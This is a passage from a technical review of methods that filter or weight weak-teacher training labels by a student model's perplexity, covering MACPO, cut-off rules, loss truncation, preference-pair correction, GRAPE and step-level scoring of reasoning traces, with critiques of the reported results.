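Choosing the lowest value would select the first answer, which the student predicts far less well. If $n$ is instead the same for every answer, the answer with the largest sum gets the lowest value, which favours long answers. Neither version matches the text around the formula.

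The version published at ICLR 2025 has the same sum. It is still most likely a typesetting error, since Lyu and colleagues call the quantity perplexity and correctly use log-probabilities in their training loss. But MACPO's results depend on what the code computed, which can't be determined from the printed formula. A quick test would be to run the released code on the four-token example, which should give 1.62 if the code is right and 0.79 if it follows the printed formula.

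### Cut-offs for a single teacher

When MACPO has only one weak teacher, it trains on all of that teacher's labels without filtering. It therefore doesn't test a cut-off, and anyone with a single teacher has to choose a rule on other grounds.

The simplest rule is a fixed cut-off, such as keeping every label with perplexity below 1.6. It treats each label independently, so it can keep nearly everything from a good batch and almost nothing from a bad one. But changing the scoring model or template requires a new cut-off.

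Keeping a fixed fraction, such as the best-scoring 60%, avoids this because only the order of the labels matters. It also fixes the size of the training set in advance. The drawback is that someone has to guess how many labels are correct. If a share $p$ of the labels is correct and the filter keeps a share $r$, then

$$\text{purity} \le \min\left(1, \frac{p}{r}\right).$$

If 60% of the labels are correct, keeping 80% of all labels gives a purity of at most 75%, however good the ranking is. Keeping 40% could give 100% purity, but it discards at least a third of the correct labels.

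A program can also estimate the cut-off from the losses themselves. If correct labels cluster at low loss and wrong ones at high loss, a histogram of the losses should have two humps. The program fits a bell curve to each hump, computes the probability that each label belongs to the low-loss group, and keeps the labels whose probability is above one half. Suppose the low group contains 60% of the labels, with a mean loss of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the high group has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The cut-off is then a loss of about 0.48, or a perplexity of 1.62.

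This rule doesn't require a guess about the error rate, but it works only if the scores form two humps that correspond to right and wrong labels. The fitting program will return two groups for any data, and those groups could just as easily separate short answers from long ones, or algebra from geometry.

A small sample of labels that have been checked for correctness makes all three rules much safer, as a later section explains. Without one, keeping a moderate fraction of the labels is probably the most robust choice, because changing the scoring model can't empty the training set.

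### Hard questions look like wrong labels

All three rules compare labels across questions. A simple model of the loss shows why that is a problem:

$$L(x, y) = d(x) + e(x, y),$$

where $d(x)$ is the part due to the question and $e(x, y)$ is the part due to the particular answer. A cut-off for wrong labels should act on $e$, but the filter only has the total.

Imagine 1,000 labels, half of them for easy questions:

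| Questions | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Loss if correct | Loss if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 450 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Hard | 150 | 350 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The student is good at spotting errors here, since it assigns wrong labels a loss 0.5 higher than correct ones on each kind of question. But a filter that keeps the half of the labels with the lowest loss keeps all 500 labels for easy questions and none for hard ones. The share of correct labels rises from 60% to 90% only because 90% of the labels for easy questions were already correct. The filter removes no errors from the easy questions and discards every correct answer to a hard one. Separate cut-offs of 0.45 for easy questions and 1.05 for hard ones would have kept all 600 correct labels and no wrong ones.

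Much of a filter's apparent accuracy may come from choosing easy questions. Overall purity alone would not show this, so it is worth measuring purity within groups of similar difficulty too.

Comparing several answers to the same question removes the problem at its source. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$L(x, y_1) - L(x, y_2) = e(x, y_1) - e(x, y_2),$$

and the question's own part cancels. What remains still reflects style and length as well as correctness.

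A single teacher can provide such a comparison if it answers each question several times with some randomness. This takes little time when the teacher is small, as the five-minute figure from MACPO suggests, but it won't help where the teacher makes the same mistake every time. An approximation that needs less compute is to group the questions by topic or source and keep the best-scoring fraction of each group.

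### Dropping high-loss labels during training

The filter described so far scores every label once, before the student trains on the selected ones. Older methods for noisy data choose which examples to use repeatedly during training. Small-loss selection, for instance, computes the loss of each example in a batch and updates the model only on the examples with the lowest loss. The idea is that a network tends to learn patterns shared by many examples before it memorizes the exceptions, so wrong labels keep a higher loss for a while.

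A network that selects its own training examples can reinforce its early mistakes. To counter this, Co-teaching (2018) trains two networks side by side, each on the low-loss examples that the other selects. Two copies of one pretrained language model would probably benefit less from this, since they start with the same errors.

*Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020) adapts the idea to models that write text. Its procedure has three parts:

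1. Train the model on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Continue training while keeping a histogram of the losses of the last 10,000 examples. Every 10,000 examples, use it to estimate the loss that separates the highest share $c$ from the rest.
3. Set the loss of any example above that value to zero, so that it has no effect on the model.

With $c = 0.4$, training leaves out roughly the worst-scoring 40% of examples at any moment. An excluded example can return later if its loss falls.

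The paper gives two reasons for starting with all the data. Losses are not very informative at the beginning of training, so an early cut would remove valid examples. Also, an example that leads a model to make up facts may still teach it to write fluent sentences.

Neither reason applies well to weak labels. A strong student can already write fluently after pretraining, so its losses should be informative from the start. The first stage could also do harm, because it trains the student on every wrong label before the filter starts. Burns and colleagues' students could begin to copy a much weaker teacher's errors early in training, so the losses on the most learnable errors may have dropped below the cut-off by the time truncation begins. For weak labels, it therefore seems better to compute the losses before training, or at least to keep the first stage very short.

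Truncation also inherits the dilution problem, since it acts on the loss of a whole example.

### Pairs of answers

Some training data consists of preference pairs, in which a person or a model has labeled one of two answers to a question as better. Comparing the two answers' perplexities can help find pairs labeled the wrong way round. If the scoring model gives the chosen answer a perplexity of 2.5 and the rejected one 1.4, the label is suspect. Both answers are to the same question, so its difficulty cancels out. The method can correct a suspect pair by reversing the label instead of deleting the pair.

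Swapping a pair's labels is riskier than deleting the pair, because a mistaken swap trains the student to prefer the worse answer, while a mistaken deletion only loses one example. Swapping makes sense only where the difference in perplexity is large and someone has checked that such differences usually indicate reversed labels, since an answer can easily have the lower perplexity because it is bland.

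*ROPO* (2024) combines filtering with weights. It repeatedly gives each pair a weight according to its estimated quality while limiting the sum of the weights, and it needs no outside model to judge the pairs. The limit on the sum is closely related to keeping a fixed fraction. In the simplest problem of this type, the program chooses weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1 so as to minimize

$$\sum_i w_i L_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i = rN,$$

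where $L_i$ is the loss of example $i$, $N$ is the number of examples and $r$ is the share to keep. The solution gives a weight of 1 to the $rN$ examples with the lowest losses and 0 to the rest (assuming no ties), which is exactly the kept-fraction rule.

A more recent method, *PLC-DPO* (2026), allows for pairs that have no clear winner. It treats each pair as correctly marked, reversed or tied. To decide, it uses a margin between the model in training and a reference model, which in this kind of training is usually a frozen earlier copy. In the usual form, the margin is

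$$\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right] - \left[\log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities under the two models, $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The margin measures how training has *changed* the probabilities, so an answer that was likely all along, perhaps because it is bland, gains nothing from that alone. A plain comparison of perplexities has no such correction. The price is that the margin is zero before training starts, so it can't clean a dataset in advance.

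### Weighting labels instead of dropping them

A cut-off treats two labels just above and just below it as if one were worthless and the other perfect. Weights avoid this, and the model's own probabilities can supply them. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, describe a family of such methods in terms of the distribution that training pushes the model towards:

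$$Q_t = \gamma_t\, \delta_{y_t} + (1 - \gamma_t)\, \tilde{\pi}_t.$$

Here $\delta_{y_t}$ puts all the probability on the label's token, $\tilde{\pi}_t$ is a distribution over the alternatives, and $\gamma_t$, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the label at that token. Ordinary fine-tuning sets $\gamma_t = 1$ everywhere. Probability-weighted fine-tuning sets $\gamma_t$ to $p$, the probability the model currently gives the token, and uses the model's current predictions for $\tilde{\pi}_t$. Since the model already matches those predictions, the $\tilde{\pi}_t$ term contributes no gradient, and the result is the ordinary loss for that token multiplied by $p$.

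The effect follows from the gradient, which determines how strongly a training step pushes up the score of the token in the label (before the model converts scores to probabilities). In ordinary fine-tuning the push is $1 - p$, and with the weight it is $p(1 - p)$:

| Probability of the token | Ordinary push | Weighted push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
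| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability have the most influence on ordinary fine-tuning, which is a problem if they are the teacher's mistakes. In the weighted version, these tokens have almost no effect. A wrong digit with probability 0.01 gets a tiny weight however many easy tokens surround it, whereas in a filter that scores whole answers, the easy tokens can dilute the digit's effect on the score.

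Giving a wrong token a low weight doesn't correct the later errors that follow from it. If the label gives 7 × 8 as 54, the student hardly learns the "54", but it learns the later "64" at nearly full weight, since "64" is probable once "54" is in the context. The weights also change during training. If other examples raise the probability of a wrong token from 0.01 to 0.1, its weight grows tenfold, and the student starts to learn a mistake that had barely affected it before.

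*SimPER* (2025), a method for training on pairs of better and worse answers, has a similar effect on whole answers. It raises the reciprocal of perplexity for the better answer and lowers it for the worse one. The gradient of $1/\text{PPL}$ is the gradient of the average log-probability multiplied by $1/\text{PPL}$, so a better answer with perplexity 1.62 has a weight of about 0.62, while one with perplexity 10 has a weight of 0.1. The worse answer is weighted the same way, so if the labels are swapped and the correct answer is highly probable, training lowers its probability with nearly full weight.

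As Xie and colleagues point out, the main limitation of weighting by the model's own probability is that a low probability can mean either that the label is doubtful or that the model lacks the knowledge fine-tuning is supposed to teach. The weight shrinks equally in both cases, and the model gets no guidance about what to write instead. A hard perplexity filter can't distinguish these cases either.

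Their own method, TARGET-SFT, keeps $p$ as the measure of trust but draws the alternatives partly from a separate teacher model:

$$\tilde{\pi}_t(v) \propto \pi_\theta(v)^{1-\eta}\, \pi_T(v)^{\eta},$$

where $v$ is a possible next token, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for it, and $\eta$ sets the teacher's influence. When the token in the label looks doubtful, training moves the student towards tokens that both models find plausible. Xie and colleagues report that this did consistently better than the alternatives in ten combinations of reasoning dataset and model.

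That result is hard to transfer to weak labels, because the extra guidance depends on the teacher's quality. If the only teacher is the weak model that wrote the label, it probably assigns high probability to its own mistake, and TARGET-SFT would bring back through $\tilde{\pi}_t$ some of the error that the small weight had suppressed. A second weak teacher that makes different mistakes would be more useful.

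## Choosing the lowest-perplexity answer among several teachers

MACPO (multi-agent contrastive preference optimization), which Lyu and colleagues released in October 2024, applies the lowest-perplexity rule to three weak teachers. In their experiments, using this rule instead of picking a teacher's answer at random adds about 3 points on average to a reward model's score by the final round, out of a total improvement of 18. The gain varies a lot between datasets.

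### One round, step by step

The teachers are Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the student is Llama 2 70B. The questions come from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, two collections of conversations in which people marked the better of two answers. HH-RLHF has separate subsets for helpfulness and harmlessness, and PKU-SafeRLHF also has safety labels.

Lyu and colleagues split the data in half. The teachers learn from the human-approved answers in the first half. For the second half they use only the questions, and the student first learns from weak labels for those questions. Each round of MACPO then goes as follows:

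1. Each teacher answers every question in the second half.
2. The current student computes the perplexity of the three answers to each question. The answer with the lowest perplexity becomes the preferred one.
3. A deliberately badly trained copy of the 70-billion-parameter model writes a rejected answer.
4. The student trains on the pair.

To make the bad copy, Lyu and colleagues train small models on examples of bad behavior, then train the large model on what those small models write. They want the rejected answers to come from a copy of the student because such answers should resemble the student's likely failures. The bad copy stays the same in every round.

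The teachers also train in each round, using the student's answers as the preferred ones and answers from badly trained copies of themselves as the rejected ones. The next round therefore starts with better teachers as well as a better student.

With only one teacher, step 2 drops out.

Step 4 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without needing a separate reward model. Its loss for one pair is

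$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant and $m$ is the margin defined in the previous section. At the start $m$ is zero, which gives a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. When $\beta m$ reaches 2, the loss is down to 0.13, and the pair has about a quarter of its original influence on the student.

DPO can widen the margin even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's likelihood falls faster. Lyu and colleagues therefore add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer, with a weight of 0.2.

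A poor choice of teacher probably does little harm in MACPO. DPO only requires the preferred answer to be better than the rejected one, and the rejected answer comes from a model that has learned to behave badly, so it is easy to improve on. The choice still has some effect, because both parts of the loss push the student towards the specific answer that is preferred.

### Lowest perplexity against a random teacher

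Lyu and colleagues scored the trained students with a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAssistant. A reward model predicts how highly people would rate an answer. These are the average scores over the three datasets, with the gain from the filter on each:

| Round | Average, lowest perplexity | Average, random teacher | Average gain | Gain on HH-Helpful | Gain on HH-Harmless | Gain on PKU-SafeRLHF |
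|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.47 | 55.35 | 4.12 | 9.01 | 0.04 | 3.31 |
| 2 | 67.35 | 64.63 | 2.72 | 1.34 | 6.59 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 67.85 | 64.50 | 3.35 | 1.92 | 7.76 | 0.37 |

The filtered version is ahead in all nine comparisons, but these are not independent tests because each round builds on the models from the previous one. Round one is the clearest comparison because the two versions have not yet diverged. By round three, the difference also includes how earlier choices affected the student and the teachers, which learn from the student's answers.

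The gain also varies by dataset. On HH-Helpful, the filter seems to have sped up improvement more than it raised the final score, since the random version rose from 49.05 in round one to 67.74 in round two and nearly caught up. On HH-Harmless, the random version plateaued at 62 to 63, while the filtered version reached 70.

The filter's gain of 0.04 on HH-Harmless in round one is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the whole round improved the score very little. Plain fine-tuning on weak labels scores 58.49 on that dataset, and one round of MACPO raises this to 59.20 with the filter or 59.16 without it.

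The results have no error bars, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller gains are real. A difference of 0.25 or 0.37 points could easily come from a different random seed. A gain of 9 points probably could not, but the same filter gains 1.34 points on the same dataset one round later, so 9 points is not a good estimate of its effect elsewhere. The comparison also somewhat understates the difference between filtered and randomly chosen labels, because a random choice among three teachers matches the filter's choice on about a third of the questions.

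### The filter's share of the improvement

After three rounds, the full method scores 18.44 points more than plain fine-tuning. With random teachers it still scores 15.09 points more.

| Dataset | Plain fine-tuning | MACPO, random teacher | MACPO, lowest perplexity | Share of the total gain lost without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-Helpful | 38.30 | 67.89 | 69.81 | 6% |
| HH-Harmless | 58.49 | 62.49 | 70.25 | 66% |
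| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51.44 | 63.12 | 63.49 | 3% |
| Average | 49.41 | 64.50 | 67.85 | 18% |

On two of the three datasets, then, the final score barely depends on the filter. Most of the improvement comes from the rest of the method. Lyu and colleagues removed three other parts in turn, and scores fell each time. These parts were the student's own badly trained copy, the repeated training of the teachers, and the use of the teachers' answers in place of the student's own.

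Even with random teachers, MACPO has a higher average than every other method in the comparison. The best of the other methods was self-rewarding, in which the student grades its own answers, and it averaged 56.57. MACPO's advantage over these methods is therefore weak evidence for perplexity filtering.

The evaluations by GPT-4 and by people also measure the whole method rather than the filter alone. GPT-4 rated MACPO's answers above those from plain fine-tuning on 76% to 89% of questions, depending on the dataset. People preferred MACPO's answers to those from another weak-to-strong method, a confidence loss based on Burns and colleagues' work, on 69% to 91%. The comparison between filtered and random answers uses only the reward model.

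Lyu and colleagues also found that MACPO works better with three teachers than with one. This can't be credited to the filter either, because going from one teacher to three adds variety and introduces selection at the same time.

### The perplexities and rewards of 100 answers

To support the rule more directly, Lyu and colleagues sampled 100 answers to helpfulness questions and computed their average perplexity under the student and their average reward:

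| Model that wrote the answers | Perplexity under the student | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (the student) | 9.80 | 37.96 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.87 | 42.94 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.95 | 42.63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.00 | 42.31 |

Among the teachers, lower perplexity goes with higher reward, but the three are very close, differing by at most 0.13 in perplexity and 0.63 in reward. Three teachers can be ranked in six ways, so the two rankings would match one time in six even if perplexity and reward were unrelated.

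The pattern reverses once the student is included. Its answers have the lowest perplexity by a wide margin and also the lowest reward, more than 4 points below the worst teacher's. If the student's answers were candidates, the lowest-perplexity rule would probably select them most of the time, and the labels would get worse.

Lyu and colleagues explain this by calling the student's own answers "familiar" and the teachers' answers "unfamiliar". They argue that the student needs good unfamiliar answers because repeated training on its own output eventually makes it worse. MACPO therefore excludes the most familiar source, the student itself, and then picks the most familiar answer from the teachers. These two steps may be consistent if there is a middle range in which an answer is different enough to teach the student something but likely enough to be good. Four averages can't show where that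 range is, though, and a new teacher that wrote very much like the student could produce answers too familiar to fall within it.

The Llama 2 teacher belongs to the same model family as the student, yet its answers have the highest perplexity of the three, so the filter does not appear simply to favor teachers from the student's family. A teacher's answers could still have lower perplexity because the student had already trained on them.

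The student's reward of 37.96 is close to the 38.30 that plain fine-tuning scores on HH-Helpful, so the table probably describes the student before the first round. At that point, the reward model scored the strong student's answers below those of all three weak teachers, probably because the teachers had learned from human-approved answers and the student only from weak labels. Llama 3 is also newer than Llama 2, so the difference in size may exaggerate the difference in ability.

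If the gain in round one is real, a scoring model can be useful even when it doesn't write better answers than the teachers. This is plausible, since recognizing a good answer and writing one are different tasks. But it also means MACPO doesn't cleanly test the original argument for the filter, which is that the student spots errors because it knows more.

#### Averages can't test a choice made question by question

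The filter never compares one teacher's average with another's. It compares three answers to a single question, and the relationship there can be quite different. Here is an invented example with two teachers:

| Question | Perplexity, teacher A | Perplexity, teacher B | Reward, teacher A | Reward, teacher B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 40 | 41 |
| 2 | 12 | 11 | 45 | 40 |
| 3 | 12 | 11 | 45 | 40 |
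| Average | 9.7 | 12.3 | 43.3 | 40.3 |

Teacher A has the lower average perplexity and the higher average reward, which fits the rule. Yet on every question, the answer with the lower perplexity has the lower reward. The filter would pick A's answer to the first question and B's answers to the other two, for an average reward of 40, compared with 41.8 for choosing at random.

A good filter can also help when teachers have identical averages, because their answers to individual questions can differ a lot. This may have happened in MACPO, where picking a teacher at random gives an expected reward of 42.63 and always using Llama 3 would give 42.94. A filter that only favored the best teacher would raise the average reward of the labels by no more than 0.31. A gain of 9 points on HH-Helpful seems too large to come from that alone, unless training greatly magnifies small differences between labels.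 Either choosing among answers to the same question was useful, or chance played a large part. Plotting perplexity differences against reward differences for pairs of answers to the same question would help to decide between these explanations.

The code behind these averages probably computed perplexity correctly, despite the formula error described in the previous section. The printed formula gives a value below 1 whenever the token probabilities add up to more than 1, as they do for almost any answer of normal length, so it can't have produced averages of 10 to 12.

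### A reward score does not check whether an answer is right

Nobody checked whether the weak labels in MACPO were correct, so there are no measurements of purity before or after filtering, or of the rates at which the filter keeps right and wrong answers. Correctness would be hard to define for many of the questions anyway, such as Lyu and colleagues' example of whether Bali is an interesting place to visit.

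After plain fine-tuning, the student answered that question in 47 words, beginning by saying that it wasn't sure what "interesting" meant. After MACPO, it wrote 115 words about beaches, temples and food. Most people would probably find the second answer more helpful, so a higher reward is reasonable. But length, confidence and detail could all raise a reward model's score without making an answer more accurate.

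Even on questions that have right answers, reward models can be poor at choosing training labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used public reward models to select a weak teacher's answers to multiple-choice knowledge questions. Six of their eight students were less accurate after training on these answers than after training on randomly selected ones. For example, a Qwen 3 student with 8 billion parameters scored 82.6% with the reward model's selection and 83.8% with the random one. The reward models and questions differ from those in MACPO, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it shows that a better reward score doesn't always mean a more accurate label.

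MT-Bench, a set of general questions that includes mathematics, reasoning and coding, is the closest MACPO comes to a test of correctness. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. MACPO scored 4.63, plain fine-tuning scored 2.11, and RLCD, a method that builds its preference pairs from contrasting prompts, scored 4.59. Lyu and colleagues give no MT-Bench score for the version with random teachers, so these scores don't show how much the filter contributed.

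The MACPO paper tests its method only for helpfulness and harmlessness, and lists mathematics, programming and question answering as future work. Those tasks could be harder for the filter, because a wrong solution to a math problem can look just like a right one. The tolerance of preference pairs for errors may not help much either, because if both answers are wrong, preferring one of them teaches the student little about the right one.

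The models are also old, dating from 2023 and 2024. A newer student might recognize errors better, but newer teachers presumably make errors that are harder to recognize, so it isn't obvious which way the result would change.

### An earlier version with image classifiers

Eight months before MACPO, Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, used a student to choose among weak teachers in image recognition, using images whose correct labels they knew. They divided the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset among two, four or eight specialist teachers, all small classifiers based on AlexNet. With eight teachers, each covered 125 categories. The student used a much stronger vision model, as in Burns and colleagues' image experiment.

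The procedure alternates between training and choosing:

1. The student first learns from a single generalist teacher.
2. It predicts a category for each image.
3. For each image, the method picks the specialist that gives the student's prediction the highest probability.
4. The student trains on that specialist's label, which may differ from its own prediction, and the process repeats with narrower specialists.

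Here the teachers score the student's answer, whereas in MACPO the student scores the teachers' answers. Both methods choose the teacher that agrees most with the student.

Liu and Alahi had true labels, so they could measure how good the student's choices were. When an oracle always picked the right specialist, each doubling of the number of specialists raised label accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. The student's choices achieved about two thirds of that improvement. MACPO has no comparable direct measurement of how much selection by the student improves the labels.

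They also kept only the labels on which the models roughly agreed (a match within the top three categories), which helped in every case they tested. With eight specialists and this filter, performance gap recovered was more than 15% better than with a single teacher. On a second dataset, which mixes photographs with sketches, clip art and other styles, six specialists improved it by 17% when the teachers supplied a single category and by 14% when they supplied probabilities.

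Choosing among teachers is much easier when they are specialists. A student that recognizes a dog but can't name the breed can still pick the specialist in dogs over the specialist in vehicles, which is certain to be wrong. Three general-purpose language models don't divide up subjects this way, and they may well all make the same mistake. Liu and Alahi say it is unclear whether their findings carry over to language.

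### Later work with weak teachers

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of MACPO's comparison with random teachers. Later methods have used some of the same components in different ways.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) is the closest in its data, since it also uses HH-RLHF, and it also has several weak models. But its weak models judge answers instead of writing them. They learn to predict rewards on the helpfulness subset and then supply preferences for the harmlessness questions. The student trains on those preferences with DPO.

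In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model predicts whether it can answer each question correctly. It trains on its own answer if it predicts that it can, and on a weak label otherwise. MACPO does nearly the reverse, using the student's answers as preferred ones for training the teachers but not for training the student. The student's poor rewards in Lyu and colleagues' sample show why the selective method needs reliable predictions.

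*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses contrastive decoding to try to get better answers in the first place. This method generates text by favoring tokens that have a higher probability under one model than under another. With weak models of 3 billion parameters, it substantially improved students of 7 and 8 billion parameters on two chat benchmarks, which again measure preference more than correctness.

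Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested combining two weak teachers on questions with known answers by keeping only the examples on which the teachers agree. Compared with random selection, this raised the score of a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 student from 74.7% to 76.7%, but lowered that of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 student from 86.0% to 85.1%. They also selected labels by the teacher's average log-probability, which has the same form as the perplexity rule but uses the weaker model's probabilities. This made little difference, giving 75.1% for the OLMo 2 student and 85.7% for the Qwen 3 student.

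## Later tests of selection by the student's own likelihood

Researchers have tested the lowest-perplexity rule more thoroughly in distillation, where a weaker student trains on answers from a stronger model. They often have several answers to each question and want to know which will teach the student most. In some studies, they first discard every answer with a wrong final result. Purity is then 100%, at least for final answers, so any effect of selecting by likelihood must come from fit.

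Such experiments can test whether likely answers make better training data than unlikely ones when both are correct, a question MACPO left open. If likely answers aren't better, a perplexity filter has a drawback even when it removes errors well. The experiments can't show whether a student's perplexity separates correct weak labels from wrong ones.

### GRAPE and the most probable response

Much of this work starts from GRAPE, which Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) introduced in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*. GRAPE takes a fixed set of instructions with several candidate responses to each. For each instruction, it keeps the response to which the base model (the student before fine-tuning) assigns the highest probability. This is close to MACPO's rule, except that GRAPE's scoring model has not yet trained on any of the teachers' answers. GRAPE needs no gradients, so it takes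 much less compute than most methods that estimate how useful an example will be.

Other methods use perplexity to choose instructions, treating a high value as a sign of difficulty. GRAPE compares only responses to the same instruction. Zhang and colleagues report that training on low-probability responses to a fixed set of instructions harmed performance.

As written, GRAPE's rule ranks responses by their total probability, which would favor short ones. *The Signal Is in the Steps* (Just, Ko and Jia, 2025) instead describes GRAPE's score as the average log-probability per token, as in perplexity. According to Just, Ko and Jia, GRAPE brought substantial gains on instruction-following benchmarks, where responses are fairly short. They asked whether it also works for reasoning traces, the long written-out solutions of reasoning models, which in their data run to more than 12,000 tokens.

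### Long solutions from one teacher and from three

In all of Just and colleagues' experiments, the candidates' final answers are correct. They began with one teacher at a time, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 student on the responses it found least likely, moderately likely or most likely. These are its average accuracies on seven math benchmarks:

| Teacher | Least likely | Middle | Most likely |
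|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.292 | 0.338 | 0.368 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.320 | 0.349 | 0.382 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.279 | 0.313 | 0.319 |

For every teacher, the first student did better when trained on more likely responses. A second student, a version of Qwen 2.5 specialized in math, also did best on the most likely responses. But the first student had scored 0.353 before fine-tuning, and only two of the nine selections improved on that. With Gemma as the teacher, even the most likely responses made it worse, so selecting by likelihood doesn't guarantee that a teacher's responses will help.

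The rule broke down when they mixed teachers. They collected traces from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 3 32B and QwQ 32B for the same 817 problems and compared two scores. Whole-response scoring is GRAPE's average over all tokens. Step scoring, which they call local average log-probability, first divides the solution into steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$. It scores each step given only the question $x$ and the $k$ steps just before it:

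$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{|s_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|s_i|} \log p(s_i^t \mid x, s_{i-k}, \dots, s_{i-1}, s_i^{<t}), \qquad \text{step score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i.$$

Here $s_i^t$ is the $t$-th token of step $i$, and $s_i^{<t}$ is the part of the step before it. Every step counts equally, however long it is. Suppose a solution has two steps, a 10-token calculation with an average log-probability of −1.0 and 90 tokens of easy commentary with an average of −0.1. If the scoring model sees the same context in both cases, the whole-response score is −0.19, while the step score is −0.55 because the calculation gets half the weight.

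For each problem, Just and colleagues then chose one of the three teachers' traces and trained students on the resulting 817 examples:

| Training data | 7B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.353 | 0.445 |
| Random choice of trace | 0.407 | 0.651 |
| Highest whole-response score | 0.412 | 0.632 |
| Lowest step score | 0.399 | 0.623 |
| Highest step score | 0.440 | 0.726 |
| All traces from QwQ 32B | 0.417 | 0.719 |

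Whole-response scoring did no better than random choice, while step scoring gained 7.5 points over random choice for the larger student. The table makes the size of that gain look more certain than it is. Three of the seven benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, and they account for over three quarters of the larger student's 9.4-point difference between step and whole-response scoring. On the other four, the average difference is 3.7 points. Similarly, whole-response scoring falls below random choice mostly because of a drop equivalent to four problems on one 40-problem benchmark.

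Taking every trace from QwQ (last row) came within 0.7 points of step scoring for the larger student. Whole-response scoring took only 7% to 9% of its traces from QwQ, while step scoring took 36% to 45%. Much of step scoring's advantage may therefore come from using the better teacher more often, and less from finding the better trace on each problem.

The scores can also rank whole teachers before any training. For the larger student, with whole-response scores converted to perplexities:

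| Teacher | Accuracy after training | Perplexity of whole responses | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 0.719 | 2.43 | −0.218 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.659 | 2.45 | −0.241 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.637 | 2.23 | −0.257 |

Step scoring ranks the three teachers correctly, including for the smaller student. Whole-response scoring puts the worst teacher first but has the other two in the right order, so Just and colleagues overstate its failure when they write that it gives the opposite order. With only three teachers, a correct ranking is fairly easy to get by luck.

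Students trained on the math traces were also tested on 198 graduate-level science questions. Without fine-tuning, the student scored 55.1%. Training on the step-scored selection raised this to 70.2%, and training on the whole-response selection raised it to 61.1%. Training on all three teachers' traces together lowered it to 43.9%.

### Why the whole-response score fails on long reasoning

One cause is that easy tokens dilute the score, since long reasoning traces are full of filler such as "Okay", "So" and restatements of the problem. Just and colleagues examined 500 long responses and added up the probabilities of the tokens in each category. Filler made up 42% of the total under whole-response scoring and 19% under step scoring. Mathematics and words that connect steps in the argument, such as "therefore", together rose from 44% to 71%.

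They also derive how long a response must be before style decides the comparison. Suppose two responses have the same number of tokens, $m$, of which $N$ carry the reasoning. In the first response, each filler token has a log-probability at least $\delta$ higher than in the second, while each reasoning token is at most $\Delta$ lower. The first response gets the higher whole-response score whenever

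$$m > \frac{N(\Delta + \delta)}{\delta}.$$

With 50 reasoning tokens, $\Delta = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that happens when a trace is longer than 10,050 tokens, as the traces in this experiment were. A difference in filler too small for a reader to notice can therefore outweigh a large difference in the reasoning.

Repetition makes the problem worse. In one of Just and colleagues' examples, a solution arrives at 177 and then repeats it twice. The student gives the last digit a probability of 16% the first time, 90.4% the second and 99.99% the third. The first figure reflects how hard the student finds the calculation, while the other two mostly reflect copying. The digit's perplexity is about 6.2 at its first occurrence but about 1.9 when averaged over all three. Repetition therefore makes a teacher's responses look more familiar to the student than they are. By their measure, the benefit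 of the full context grew towards the end of responses for all three teachers and was largest for Qwen 3, which whole-response scoring wrongly ranked first.

Cutting off the earlier context removes much of this advantage. When Just and colleagues gave the scoring model 5% to 25% of the preceding steps, its scores ranked the teachers in the right order. With 50% to 75%, Qwen 3 ranked first again.

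Just and colleagues suggest that step scoring works because students learn individual steps and recombine them in new solutions. To test this, they used embeddings to find the closest match in the training data for each text. Steps from solutions to new problems had an average similarity of 0.935 to their closest match, compared with 0.760 for whole solutions. The explanation is plausible, but this result only weakly supports it. The traces have roughly 100 to 300 steps each, so 817 of them contain more than 80,000 steps, and a short, routine step is far more likely to have a near-copy in the data than a long solution is.

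A falling training loss doesn't rule out a bad selection, either. The 32B student reached a lower loss on the whole-response selection than on the step-scored one, because familiar filler is easy to fit, but it was less accurate afterwards.

### Stronger teachers don't always teach better

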